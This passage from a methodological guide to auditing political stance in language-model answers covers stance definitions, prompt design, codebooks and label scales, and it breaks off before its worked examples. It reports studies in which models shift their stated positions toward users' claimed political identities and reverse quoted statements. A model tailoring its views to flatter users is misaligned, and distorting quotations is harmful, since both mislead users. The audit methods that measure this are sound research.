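The most useful definition for an audit combines the text-based reading with the conditions. A model's stance on an issue is the distribution of stance labels over the answers it gives under stated conditions: the model version and settings, the prompts, the languages and any persona or information about the user. If P₁(s) is the share of answers with stance s under the first condition, and w₁ is the weight that the auditor gives to that condition, the overall share is:

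P(s) = w₁P₁(s) + w₂P₂(s) + … + wₖPₖ(s)

The overall share is an average across languages, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose a model backs Greece in 90% of its answers in Greek and 20% of those in Turkish. With equal weights, the overall share is 55%. If the weights match usage and four-fifths of questions are in Turkish, it is 34%. Neither figure describes what users see in Greek or in Turkish, so the auditor should also report the results for each language.

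If an audit publishes only the average score, readers also can't tell how the scores were distributed. On Chalkidis's five-point scale, a model that always scores 3 and a model that scores 1 half the time and 5 the other half both have a lean of zero. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on a similar distinction in research on voters, who can appear moderate because they have no opinions, because their opinions are moderate, or because their strong opinions cancel out.

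### The missing outside check

A researcher who infers from a tweet that its writer supports vaccination can check by asking the writer. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) did something similar in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*. They used a repeated survey of Americans in 2020 and early 2021 whose respondents could volunteer their Twitter names. The researchers labelled the stance of 1,372 tweets by 1,129 respondents on Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines, then compared the labels with the same people's survey answers.

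Some labels were more reliable than others. Excluding people whose survey answers were neutral, over 90% of those whose tweets seemed to support Trump or oppose masks, vaccines or lockdowns had said the same in the survey. But about 30% of those whose tweets seemed to favour masks or vaccines, and about 25% of those whose tweets seemed to oppose Trump, had given the opposite answer in the survey. These error rates are probably higher than they would be in a random sample, because Joseph and colleagues deliberately sampled similar numbers of people from each survey stance, even though only 15% of respondents, for example, were against masks.

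The annotators recovered almost none of the neutral stances. In the survey, 44% of respondents were neutral on vaccines and 37% on lockdowns, by the researchers' definitions. Many people seem to have tweeted only after making up their minds, which fits the rarity of neutral tweets in Mohammad and colleagues' collection.

People changing their minds explains part of the mismatch between tweets and survey responses. For example, people who were wary of a vaccine in 2020 sometimes tweeted happily about getting one later. But this can't explain all of it, because two survey responses from the same person agreed more often than a survey response and a tweet did, regardless of the time between them. The mismatches also tended to make people look more liberal on Twitter than in the survey, perhaps because of what they felt comfortable posting. Joseph and colleagues conclude that neither source can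 simply be treated as a person's true opinion.

A survey can reach the person who wrote a tweet, and that person can report how they voted or say that an annotator misunderstood them. Giving a model a questionnaire only produces more model answers, and these can change with the format of the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or with words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries whose residents had answered the same questions.

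A questionnaire can also lead a model to state an opinion it wouldn't otherwise express. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, tested GPT-4 on 62 political statements. The model gave a direct opinion on 8% of them when asked openly and on about 80% when it had to choose an option. The newsletter's broader objection is that nobody has clearly defined what a model's "opinion" is, so researchers can't tell whether a questionnaire measures it.

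An auditor could compare the questionnaire with another kind of task. Barmettler gave 66 models the 2023 Smartvote questionnaire, which matches Swiss voters with candidates, and asked nine leading ones to vote in 48 real referendums. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. Eight of the nine gave usable referendum results in the main test, and most of those eight agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how far left its votes were (correlation –0.25), although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

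Barmettler interprets the referendum results as closer to political behaviour than the questionnaire answers. But the models' votes had no consequences and were also answers to prompts. Some models' training data may also have included the referendum outcomes. GPT-5.4 matched the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, which could reflect memorised outcomes as well as moderation. Grok voted yes only three times, and it rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. A count of its "against" labels would therefore reflect a reluctance to approve changes rather than support for a political side.

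Researchers can also look inside some models. Bućan and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues that found political ideology represented as a direction in a model's internal activity. This is a separate source of evidence, but researchers find such a direction by fitting it to texts whose politics they already know. The direction can show that a model distinguishes left from right, but not whether its next answer will lean left or right.

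If several tasks and prompts give the same result, the auditor can be more confident that it extends beyond one test. If the results differ, the auditor has no independent record of the model's opinion to show which is right. The auditor can still compare the labels with readers' ratings, which tests whether the labels fit the answers but not whether the model holds any opinion.

### Longer, calmer and more balanced texts

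Tweets are short, and many of the political tweets researchers collect are partisan or sarcastic. Chatbot answers are typically longer and more even in tone, and they often present both sides. These differences make some parts of stance labelling easier and others harder.

Sarcasm should cause less trouble in model answers than in tweets. It was one reason coders disagreed about the tone of the Kavanaugh tweets, but a model seldom uses it when answering a plain question. An auditor should still read a sample of answers before relying on this, especially if the prompts ask for jokes or for replies to hostile posts. When the prompt is itself a social media post, the model can misread sarcasm in it, as some of the WorldPOLL cases show.

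Neutral answers matter much more in model output than in tweets. In the WorldPOLL tests, instruction tuning raised the share of neutral responses from 3% to 22% for Gemma, from 0% to 11% for Llama and from 5% to 16% for Qwen. Merging "neutral" and "no clue", as Mohammad and colleagues did for tweets, would therefore put many careful two-sided replies in the same category as refusals and answers that miss the point, although these mean very different things to a user.

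Model answers are also longer than tweets, so one answer may take different positions on different parts of a broad target. It might support closing stadiums during an epidemic, oppose closing schools and remain undecided about restaurants. Joseph and colleagues found this problem even in tweets, where parents who complained about homeschooling often supported lockdowns as health policy. Annotators struggled to give such tweets a single label. Neither annotator was very confident about 61% of the lockdown tweets, and for those tweets Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.40. A 400-word answer has room for many more such conflicts, so a broad target like "lockdowns" may need to be split into several narrower ones.

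A stance classifier that works on one kind of text may also fail on another. The ready-made classifier that Faulborn and colleagues first tried performed poorly on model answers. After they trained it on 1,320 hand-labelled answers, its F1 roughly doubled to 0.93, counting only the labels in which the classifier was at least 90% confident.

### Running the same model again

An auditor can send two wordings of a prompt to the same model and compare the answers. If memory features are off, the model answers the second with no memory of the first. Researchers who study tweets cannot make this comparison, because they cannot return a user to the moment before a tweet, change one word of what the user had read and see what the user writes instead. A survey experiment can give two wordings to two random groups, but it measures only the average difference between the groups.

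*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tests whether a model's score depends on who appears to be asking. It keeps 500 survey questions and their answer options fixed and adds one sentence in which the user claims to be a conservative Republican. Across six models, the share of answers closer to those of Democrats than Republicans fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. When the user instead claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the share changed by no more than five points. This shows that the drop came from the claimed political identity rather than from adding an introduction.

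Triedman and Shmatikov kept the question neutral and changed the arguments that came with it. On many issues, most models moved towards the side with more arguments. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which became 12.2% more favourable to a TikTok ban when given one-sided arguments against it. Claude Opus 4, which had often refused to take a side on issues such as gun control, refused much less once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

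A single rerun can mislead because models vary without any change in the prompt. Suppose that a model supports the rent cap in 60% of its answers to each of two wordings. One answer to each wording will disagree 48% of the time:

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

Taking the majority of three answers to each wording lowers the chance of a false reversal only to 46%. If the model supports the cap 95% of the time, the chance is about 10% with single answers and 1% with majorities of three. Some of the changes that Alali and colleagues counted may be false reversals, since they sent each prompt once at a setting that encourages varied answers. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their main conditions three more times and found that the ordinary variation between runs was much smaller than the shift they had measured.

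Changing one word, such as a name, can also change more than one thing about a prompt, and translation replaces the whole prompt. A company may update its model between runs, so an auditor should send the prompt versions in random order over a short period. Bućan and colleagues collected their 63,700 answers in two days. Even a perfect comparison shows only that a word affected the answers, not which answers express the model's true view, if it has one.

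### What remains of the distinction between tone and stance

The distinction between sentiment and stance also applies to model answers, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the text. An auditor must still name the target of the stance, and a better sentiment scorer still measures only tone.

Correlations between sentiment and stance measured in tweets don't carry over to model answers, because sarcasm may be rarer in the answers and politeness more common, even on the same subject. The auditor has to estimate them again from answers produced under the conditions of the audit.

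The formula for the positive share also still works, with p as the share of favouring answers among those that take a side. If n is the share of answers that take no side, and c the share of those with positive wording, it becomes:

positive share = (1 – n) × [b + p(a – b)] + nc

Balanced answers shrink the difference in tone further. In the earlier example, two models differed by 40 points in their support for the rent cap but by only 8 points in tone. If 60% of each model's answers take no side, and those answers are equally positive for both models, the gap in tone falls to 3.2 points. An auditor would then need roughly six times as many answers to detect it.

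## Choosing prompts that reveal the model's position

A model's stance depends on the conditions under which it answers, so an auditor's prompts determine what the audit measures. The auditor has to choose the issues, the kinds of request, the user stance (the position a prompt expresses or presupposes) and the source of the prompts.

Much of the evidence on how to choose prompts comes from two projects. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built almost 2.5 million prompts in which a user asks for help writing about a political issue. Chalkidis extended their method to other kinds of request and tested whether the way an auditor constructs prompts affects the result.

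Chalkidis's audit covers immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three conflicts: Israel–Palestine, Russia–Ukraine, and the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. For each topic, it combines three kinds of request with three user stances, one for each pole and one neutral, and uses 50 prompts per combination. Chalkidis made one set of 2,700 prompts from templates and had a language model write another set of the same size. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini and xAI's Grok 4.3 answered the prompts, and a panel of model judges labelled the lean of the answers on a scale from –2 to +2.

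### Issues

Röttger and colleagues took their issues from what people ask chatbots. They collected 1.77 million opening messages from five sets of real conversations, selected about 32,000 about politics, and used software to group similar ones. After discarding groups of spam, very toxic messages and other unsuitable material, they drew one issue from each of the 212 remaining groups. They kept the wording specific, for example "the legalization of marijuana" rather than "marijuana".

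Users do raise these issues, but not all of them are contested. Twenty-five concern crime or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, and few people would want a balanced essay on those. An auditor should report them separately from issues on which reasonable people disagree.

News coverage is a better source of issues than chat logs for an audit of a particular country's politics. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) grouped 13,374 American and Chinese news articles and chose 30 issues about each country. They put these issues into 100 IssueBench templates in English and Chinese. On the issues about China, the share of DeepSeek-V3's texts that were exclusively favourable was 10.9% in English and 30.2% in Chinese. A list drawn only from American chat logs might have contained too few of these issues to reveal the difference.

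OpenAI took issues from party platforms, and Osman and colleagues took them from politicians' posts. Issues from these sources are likely to divide political camps, but users may seldom ask a chatbot about these issues.

Each issue also needs two opposing positions that people actually hold. IssueBench creates its one-sided versions by adding phrases such as "being a good idea" to the issue. Chalkidis criticises this method because it produces positions like "climate change is good", when people actually disagree about how severe climate change is and how much governments should do about it. Chalkidis therefore contrasts climate urgency, which favours binding targets and a fossil-fuel phase-out, with climate moderation, which stresses costs, adaptation and doubts about the projected severity.

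### Kinds of request

Chalkidis distinguishes requests for writing help, information and opinions, but real use is more varied. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examined 167,382 political conversations, also has categories for processing documents and for political mobilisation.

#### Writing help

People often ask chatbots to write, and the texts may reach other readers. Writing requests are also easy to recognise and produce in large numbers. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models with 636,000 of their writing prompts. When the prompt named an issue without taking a side, most of each model's texts shared one stance label on at least 70% of the issues. For GPT-4o mini, this happened on 180 of the 212 issues. The most common label was neutral on 69 of these and favoured one side on the other 111.

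Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, using opinions collected by a voting website. On a scale from –1 to +1, the models' positions differed on average by 0.27 from those of Democratic voters and by 0.77 from those of Republican voters. The website's users were volunteers, and 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

If a user asks for an essay in favour of a policy and the model writes one, the essay shows more about whether the model follows instructions than about its own position. With model-written prompts, GPT 5.4 mini's texts on climate change had a lean of –1.98 when users wanted a case for urgency and +1.00 when they wanted a case for moderation. When users with the same two stances asked for information instead, the leans were closer together, at –0.78 and –0.02. Averaging the essays with the other answers would make the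 result depend heavily on how many essays the auditor had requested for each side.

One-sided requests are still useful for comparing how well a model serves each side. GPT 5.4 mini complied almost completely with requests for urgency essays but only partly with those for moderation essays. In IssueBench, GPT-4o mini consistently wrote positive texts on request for 167 issues and negative ones for 197. The more often a model praised something without instructions, the less often it produced wholly negative texts about it when asked (correlation –0.58). On 77 issues, GPT-4o mini usually mentioned unrequested drawbacks when asked for a positive text.

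A fair comparison needs matched requests. Amayuelas and colleagues follow a method from Anthropic that pairs a request for one side with a request for the other, then compares how fully the model complies with each and how much it hedges. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects with similar roles, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and asks for both praise and criticism of each.

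#### Information and opinions

Prompts that request information or opinions give better evidence of the position a model takes by default than prompts that instruct it to argue for a side. Information requests are useful for finding slant because users may expect only facts in the answer. Opinion requests are the most direct way to ask for the model's position, though the model may decline to take a side.

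Requests for information and requests for opinions are hard to tell apart. When people labelled the purpose of real prompts in Chalkidis's study, their agreement with the intended labels, corrected for chance, was 0.97 for writing help but only 0.40 for information and 0.27 for opinions. They often treated questions such as "Is it ethical to deport illegal immigrants to Rwanda?" as requests for information. Chalkidis counts a question as an opinion request if it calls for a value judgement or a prediction. Another auditor could reasonably use a different rule, so auditors should publish their rule along with their results.

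### User stance

A prompt can be slanted without stating an opinion. "Why is immigration so bad for wages?" presupposes that immigration lowers them. A user can also mention only one side's facts, adopt its framing or cite a source associated with it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) separates three sources of political information in a prompt: contested terms, politically loaded premises and details about the user. Auditors should distinguish these because a model should respond to them differently. It should correct a false premise, but a user's party membership usually shouldn't change the facts in its answer.

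To label a prompt's stance, Chalkidis's annotators asked whether a cooperative chatbot that simply did what the prompt requested would produce one-sided content. If so, the prompt takes that side. If the chatbot would give an open or balanced answer, the prompt is neutral. The guidelines apply the rule to several difficult cases:

| Prompt | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "What are the main arguments that the strikes on Iran were justified?" | For the strikes | It requests only one side's case |
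| "People say AI will destroy jobs — explain why they're wrong." | For AI | It asks for a rebuttal of the other side |
| "Tell me about the climate hoax" | For climate moderation | It uses a loaded term |
| "Did Russia have any legitimate security reasons for invading Ukraine?" | Neutral | It is an open question |
| "This whole immigration debate is exhausting, can you just explain what is going on?" | Neutral | It expresses a feeling but takes no side |

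The label describes the prompt rather than the person who wrote it, who may only be doing a school assignment.

#### Emotion without a position

The last row of the table follows from the guidelines' principle that an emotive tone is not by itself a stance. Emotion in a prompt can affect the tone of an answer, and therefore its sentiment score, without changing the position the answer takes.

Suppose one user asks, "What are the arguments for and against the rent cap?" Another writes, "I'm worn out and miserable from all the shouting about the rent cap. What are the arguments for and against it?" Both prompts are neutral. A model might give the first user this answer:

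> A cap would protect tenants from sudden increases. It could also discourage developers from building.

It might give the second user the same information with some sympathy:

> I'm sorry this has been so miserable and exhausting. A cap would protect tenants from sudden increases. It could also discourage developers from building.

Both of these invented answers are neutral about the cap, but the second has a more negative tone. If users sounded more distressed about one policy than another, the sentiment scores could differ even though the model was neutral on both.

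To measure the effect of emotion, an auditor must change a prompt's tone without changing the position it expresses. In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, Bardol (2025) gave GPT-4 positive, neutral and negative versions of 52 questions. But one "positive" version begins "Isn't it obvious that justice is tougher for people from minorities?", while the negative version calls the same claim dubious. These prompts express opposite positions, so a difference between the answers could be a response to the position rather than the tone.

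OpenAI's prompts have a similar limitation, because the emotionally charged versions are all either liberal or conservative. OpenAI found moderate bias in answers to charged prompts, especially liberal ones, but the emotion, the stronger political stance or both could have caused it. Adding a distressed but politically neutral version of each question would help separate the two effects.

#### How far models follow the user

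A model that adjusts its position towards the user's is accommodating the user. An auditor can measure this as a shift from the neutral setting:

shift = lean with one-sided prompts – lean with neutral prompts

The values show how GPT 5.4 mini leans on information requests written by a model. Negative values mean it leans toward the first pole named in each row, and positive values toward the second.

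| Issue and poles | Neutral prompts | Prompts for first pole | Prompts for second pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate: urgency / moderation | –0.39 | –0.78 | –0.02 |
| Immigration: expansive / restrictive | –0.02 | –0.78 | –0.04 |
| AI: beneficial / harmful | about 0 | –1.00 | 0.56 |
| Israel–Palestine: pro-Israel / pro-Palestine | 0.02 | –0.12 | 0.29 |
| Russia–Ukraine: pro-Russia / pro-Ukraine | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
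| Strikes on Iran: pro-US and Israel / pro-Iran | 0.00 | –0.04 | 0.23 |

On the war in Ukraine, the model moved 1.09 points towards pro-Ukrainian users and did not move towards pro-Russian ones. On immigration, it moved towards users who favoured openness but not those who favoured restriction. Chalkidis concludes that the model shifts towards users' views only in the direction it already leans overall, except on the topic of AI.

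The climate results fit this conclusion less well. The model's answers started on the urgency side and never favoured moderation, but they shifted almost equally towards users who stressed urgency (0.39) and users who stressed moderation (0.37). For opinion requests on climate, the shifts were uneven, at 0.74 and 0.16 respectively.

On immigration and the strikes on Iran, the model had almost no lean with neutral prompts. The evidence for its "own lean" on these topics is therefore mainly the accommodation that the lean is supposed to explain. The pattern also varies between models. On Israel–Palestine, Grok 4.3's answers to information requests moved about equally towards pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian users.

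Törnberg and Schimmel found the opposite asymmetry. All six of their models moved much further towards a user who claimed to be conservative than towards one who claimed to be progressive, and the models that leaned furthest left at the start tended to move furthest right. Their prompts stated the user's identity and offered fixed survey answers, whereas Chalkidis put the user's position into the request and judged free text. A model that already chooses the answers Democrats prefer also has little room to move further left. Auditors cannot safely assume either pattern, so they should include prompts for both sides as well as neutral ones.

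### Sources of prompts

Chat logs contain requests that people really made, but an auditor can't control what the logs cover. Chalkidis found 1,313 real prompts on the six topics. They included 104 neutral information requests about climate change but only one request for help with writing in favour of immigration. Just four concerned the strikes on Iran, because most of the logs predated them. Of the 54 combinations of topic, request and user stance, only seven had more than 50 prompts.

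Röttger and colleagues made their prompt templates by removing the issue and any sign of a stance from real writing requests, while keeping the spelling mistakes. For example, "write me a positive poeem about trump getting indicted using the line fat donald" became "write me a poeem about", followed by a slot for any issue. They combined 3,916 templates with 212 issues, each in neutral, positive and negative versions, for a total of 2,490,576 prompts. Because every issue appears in the same templates, differences in the type of text requested can't explain differences in results between issues.

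The method works less well for questions. Chalkidis had great difficulty finding real requests for information or opinions that split cleanly into a template and a topic. One that did was "What is the essence of marriage?", but its template also produced "What is the essence of the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine?", which few people would type.

A language model can write prompts for every combination without forcing them into a fixed form. Chalkidis gave Claude Opus 4.8 a description of each topic and its poles, 20 real prompts as examples, and instructions to make the two sides equally forceful. To test realism, three people ranked 120 sets of three prompts, one from each source, by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Ties were allowed, and first place went to:

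| Source | Share of first places | Average rank (lower is more realistic) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 39.2% | 1.25 |
| Templates | 24.7% | 1.53 |
| Language model | 36.1% | 1.26 |

The three people often disagreed, and 83% of their rankings included a tie, so the rankings are modest evidence that model-written prompts look like real ones. The evidence on user stance is clearer. Two people's labels matched the intended stance almost perfectly for the model-written prompts (0.97 after correcting for chance) but less well for the templated ones (0.69).

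#### Neutral prompts that take a side

The two methods gave very different results on some topics. The table below shows GPT 5.4 mini's lean on prompts meant to be neutral. Negative values on climate favour urgency, and positive values on the war favour Ukraine.

| Topic and request | Templates | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, information | –1.63 | –0.39 |
| Climate, opinion | –1.03 | –0.30 |
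| Climate, writing help | –1.56 | –0.06 |
| Russia–Ukraine, information | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Russia–Ukraine, opinion | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| Russia–Ukraine, writing help | 1.36 | 0.02 |

Across all 18 neutral settings, GPT 5.4 mini's answers were on average 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with model-written prompts. For Grok 4.3, the averages were 0.36 and 0.05. Most of GPT 5.4 mini's difference comes from the six settings in the table, where the two methods differ by an average of 1.07 points. In the other twelve, they differ by about 0.10.

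Chalkidis attributes the difference to the topic phrase inserted into the templates. The climate phrase was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response". Asking a model to explain the appropriate response seems to imply that the problem is serious enough to need one. The war phrase was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which Chalkidis thinks the model interpreted as implying that the invasion was unjustified. Even templates meant to support Russia produced pro-Ukrainian answers, with a lean of 0.96 for information requests, because "being justified" came after "invasion".

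An earlier version of the climate phrase referred to "the severity" of climate change and produced even stronger leans. Only the topic phrase in the templates changed, which supports Chalkidis's explanation. Wording may also have affected the results of IssueBench, where the issues on which GPT-4o mini was most consistently positive include "environmental sustainability" and "helping the homeless", both of which already sound desirable.

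However, the topic phrase may not account for the whole difference. Chalkidis's examples of neutral, model-written information requests include "What was the Kyoto Protocol?" and a question about the legal difference between economic migrants and refugees. Even a model with a strong lean could answer these neutrally, because they aren't about the main dispute. Every template question is about the disputed subject. The lean of –0.39 may be low partly because some of the questions gave the model little chance to take a side. Asking the same questions with different topic phrases would test this directly.

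The study is also limited to two models and English prompts. A single model wrote all the generated prompts, so they reflect that model's version of partisan speech. Chalkidis did not check whether the prompts for opposing sides were equally forceful. The result still shows that an auditor can't assume a prompt is neutral just because its author meant it to be. People who don't know the intended labels should check a sample of the prompts before the audit begins.

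### A worked grid

The following invented prompts cover a proposed rent cap. The one-sided prompts in each row have similar wording so that neither side sounds more insistent.

| Request | For the cap | Neutral | Against the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing help** | "write a short letter telling the council to bring in the rent cap" | "write a short leaflet giving both sides of the rent cap debate" | "write a short letter telling the council to reject the rent cap" |
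| **Information** | "how much will tenants lose if the city doesn't cap rents?" | "what happened to rents and building in cities that capped rents?" | "how many new homes will we lose if the city caps rents?" |
| **Opinion** | "the rent cap is only fair to tenants, don't you think?" | "should the city bring in the rent cap? i can see both sides" | "the rent cap is really unfair to landlords, don't you think?" |

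The neutral information and opinion prompts give the best evidence of the model's default lean. Comparing the answers to these prompts with the answers to prompts that lean to either side shows how far the model accommodates users. The one-sided writing requests show whether it helps both sides equally. To test the effect of emotion, the auditor can add "I'm so tired of all the shouting about this" to copies of the neutral prompts. If this changes the tone of the answers but not their stance, a sentiment score reflects the user's mood.

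Each cell needs more than one prompt. With 50 differently worded prompts and labels that have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error on a cell's lean is about 0.28. The auditor should report each cell separately, because an average over the grid would mix the model's default position with its compliance and its accommodation of users.

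## Writing stance labels for model answers

A codebook is a set of written rules for labelling texts. Without one, two people may label the same answer about a rent cap differently, because one takes the closing line "reasonable people disagree" as a sign of neutrality and the other ignores it.

### The target and its poles

A codebook starts with a proposition, such as "The city should cap yearly rent increases at 3%." Pole A is the view that the city should do this, and pole B is the view that it should not.

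A topic is not always specific enough to define a stance label. Röttger and colleagues labelled each text as for or against the issue named in the prompt. This works for "capitalism", but their issues also include "the Yugoslav Wars", and it is unclear what a text in favour of those would argue. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the audit of the 2026 Swedish election, mostly uses propositions such as "Sweden should adopt the euro". However, one of its 107 items is "How does AI affect society?", which no text can agree or disagree with.

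The codebook should also list views that labellers might assign to the wrong pole. A call for more social housing is compatible with supporting or opposing the cap. Someone who wants a 6% cap rejects the 3% proposition but accepts rent control in principle, so the auditor has to decide in advance how to label that position.

Broad poles make such cases more common. Chalkidis's poles on climate change combine views about how severe the problem is with views about what governments should do. An answer could call the problem an emergency and still prefer adaptation to binding targets. Chalkidis acknowledges that people can combine elements of both poles into a position that matches neither. If many answers do this, the auditor should split the target into two propositions.

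The codebook should leave out which party takes which side of a proposition, so that labellers compare each answer with the proposition and not with their own idea of left and right. The auditor can keep the parties' positions in a separate table.

### The five-point scale

Röttger and colleagues, Chalkidis and the Swedish audit all use a scale with five labels and a separate category for refusals. Applied to the rent cap, it looks like this:

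| Label | Meaning | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sides exclusively with pole A | Gives only reasons for the cap |
| 2 | Sides substantially with pole A | Backs the cap but admits that some landlords may sell |
| 3 | Neutral or ambivalent | Gives both cases about equally, or takes no side |
| 4 | Sides substantially with pole B | Opposes the cap but admits that it would help some tenants |
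| 5 | Sides exclusively with pole B | Gives only reasons against the cap |
| Refusal | Does not do what the user asked | Declines to discuss the cap |

The boundaries between label 3 (neutral) and labels 2 and 4 affect the results most. Röttger and colleagues reserved 2 and 4 for texts that side "overwhelmingly" with one pole, which they put at 90%. Chalkidis lowered the threshold to "substantially", or 75%, because answers that clearly favoured one side, but by less than 90%, would otherwise have counted as neutral.

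Two audits with different thresholds could report different leans for identical answers. Suppose 30 of 100 answers devote about 80% of their argument to supporting the cap and the other 70 are balanced. Under the 90% rule, every answer gets a 3 and the lean is zero. Under the 75% rule, those 30 answers get a 2 and the lean is –0.30.

Labellers can't measure such percentages exactly, so they need a rule for weighing an answer's conclusion against the rest of its content. One workable rule is to judge the side by the stated conclusion and the strength by how much attention the answer gives the other side. If the answer draws no conclusion, or says only that reasonable people disagree, labellers judge both by the balance of its arguments.

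#### From labels to a lean

The lean is the average label, excluding refusals, minus 3. For example, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* reports 77 responses by Grok 4.3 in the Swedish audit to the proposition that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Eleven got label 1 (only in favour), one got label 2, 25 got label 3, 17 got label 4 and 20 got label 5. The other three were refusals.

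average label = (11×1 + 1×2 + 25×3 + 17×4 + 20×5) / 74 = 256/74 = 3.46

lean = 3.46 – 3 = 0.46 towards opposition

The Swedish audit reverses the sign, so positive numbers mean agreement, and reports –0.459. Both conventions give the same information, but a reader comparing two audits has to check which one each uses.

Half of the 74 texts opposed the proposition, most of them exclusively, while a third were neutral and a sixth supported it. Few were mildly opposed, although a lean of 0.46 suggests mild opposition.

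The average also treats each step on the scale as the same size, a limitation that Chalkidis acknowledges. A model with 100 answers labelled 2 has a lean of –1, and so does a model with 50 labelled 1 and 50 labelled 3. The first model always mentions the other side's case, whereas the second leaves it out half the time.

### Four kinds of neutral answer

Label 3, the neutral label, covers answers that a user would find very different. Auditors can keep the label so that their results remain comparable with other audits, and add a second code for the kind of neutrality. Refusals get their own code outside the scale.

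| Code | What the answer does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Presents both sides' cases about equally | "A cap would protect current tenants. It would also make building less profitable." |
| No position | Describes the subject without either side's case | "A rent cap is a legal limit on yearly increases." |
| Hedged | Discusses the merits but avoids committing itself | "A cap could be a good idea, although it might not be. A lot depends on the details." |
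| Refusal | Does not do the task | "I can't discuss local politics." |

The right code can depend on the prompt. The definition in the second row is a complete reply to "What is a rent cap?" but an evasion of "Should the city bring in a rent cap?" Labellers therefore need to see the prompt and record whether the answer responds to it.

The label "balanced" describes an answer without rating its quality. As Chalkidis points out, presenting two sides as equally weighty is a choice that has consequences. If one side relies on a false claim about what rent caps did elsewhere, giving that claim equal space may mislead the user.

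#### What a lean of zero can mean

A lean of zero can describe very different models. Here are three invented sets of 100 answers:

| Labels | Lean | Average distance from 3 | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers labelled 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 labelled 1 and 50 labelled 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 labelled 1 and 5 labelled 5 | 0 | 2 | 90 |

Every user of the second model gets a one-sided answer, although the average is neutral. Adding the average distance from 3 to the report reveals this:

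average distance = (|s₁ – 3| + |s₂ – 3| + … + |s_N – 3|) / N

This figure does not distinguish the second model from the third, which refuses 90% of requests, so the refusal rate is also needed. A model that always gives a balanced account and one that always hedges both score zero. An auditor should therefore publish the number of answers with each label and each neutral code, as well as the lean.

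Refusals can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose 50 users who favour the cap and 50 who oppose it ask for information. The model gives balanced answers to all the supporters and to ten of the opponents, and refuses the other 40. The lean is zero because every scored answer is a 3, yet the model refused 80% of the opponents. Audits therefore need to report refusal rates separately for each user stance.

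### Rules for hard cases

"The tenants' union expects the cap to prevent evictions" reports a view without adopting it. Labellers should treat a reported view as the answer's own only if the answer endorses it. An answer that draws no conclusion can still be labelled 2 or 4 if nearly all the views it reports come from one side, or 1 or 5 if the other side is missing.

Models may also misreport the views they quote. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, analysed 10,850 news articles that seven models wrote from a collection of political statements. In 33–38% of quotations, the models changed a supporter's statement to express the opposite view, despite instructions not to distort it. An article that quotes three supporters and three opponents may therefore look balanced even though the auditor supplied statements from five supporters and one opponent. When the auditor provides the source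 material, labellers should compare the quotations with it and record any reversals in a separate column.

A letter against a proposed cap gets label 5 whether or not the user asked for an opposing letter, because the label describes only the text. A separate column records the request. The auditor then calculates the model's default lean from neutral prompts only and reports responses to one-sided prompts as a compliance rate. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* defines compliance as the share of texts labelled 1 or 2 when the prompt calls the proposal a good idea, and 4 or 5 when it calls it a bad idea. The six models' average compliance rates were 83–93% for supportive prompts and 97–99% for hostile ones.

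Criticism of a rival sometimes implies support for the target. "The campaign to stop the cap will put thousands of families at risk of eviction" supports the cap, because an opponent would hardly write it. "A total rent freeze would be reckless" does not show a position on the cap, because both a supporter of a moderate cap and someone who rejects all rent controls could write it. Labellers can check whether a person at the other pole could easily have written the same words. If so, the sentence is not evidence of a position on the target. Where the inference depends on outside knowledge, such as which party proposed the cap, the codebook should state the fact so that every labeller uses it.

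An answer about housing policy may support a rent cap, oppose a tax on empty homes and take no position on planning rules. It needs a separate label for each target, because an average would not describe its stance on any of them. An answer can also take different positions on parts of the same target, for example by supporting the cap for existing tenancies and rejecting it for new ones. If only a few answers do this, the auditor can label them 3 and add a note, but if many do, the auditor should write a separate proposition for each part and label the answers again.

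Any two-sided answer must start with one side, so order alone should not change the label. But if 90 of 100 balanced answers open with the case for the cap, the model may be favouring the cap by emphasis, as in the Princeton audit of ChatGPT. Labellers should therefore record which side comes first. They should also estimate each side's share of the argument, so that another researcher can apply the 90% threshold to the same data.

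### A separate column for tone

Labellers record tone as positive, negative, or neutral/mixed. Mohammad and colleagues asked what kind of language the speaker of a tweet was using, and the same question works for model answers. It is best to label tone in a separate round, without showing the proposition, because a labeller who has just marked an answer as "against" may judge its wording to be harsher than it is.

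Sympathy for the user counts only in the tone column. Once the tone and stance columns are both filled in, the auditor can also check whether a sentiment score would be a usable proxy for stance.

### Five labelled answers

These invented answers concern the proposition that the city should cap yearly rent increases at 3%.

Answer 1 replies to a neutral request for an opinion:

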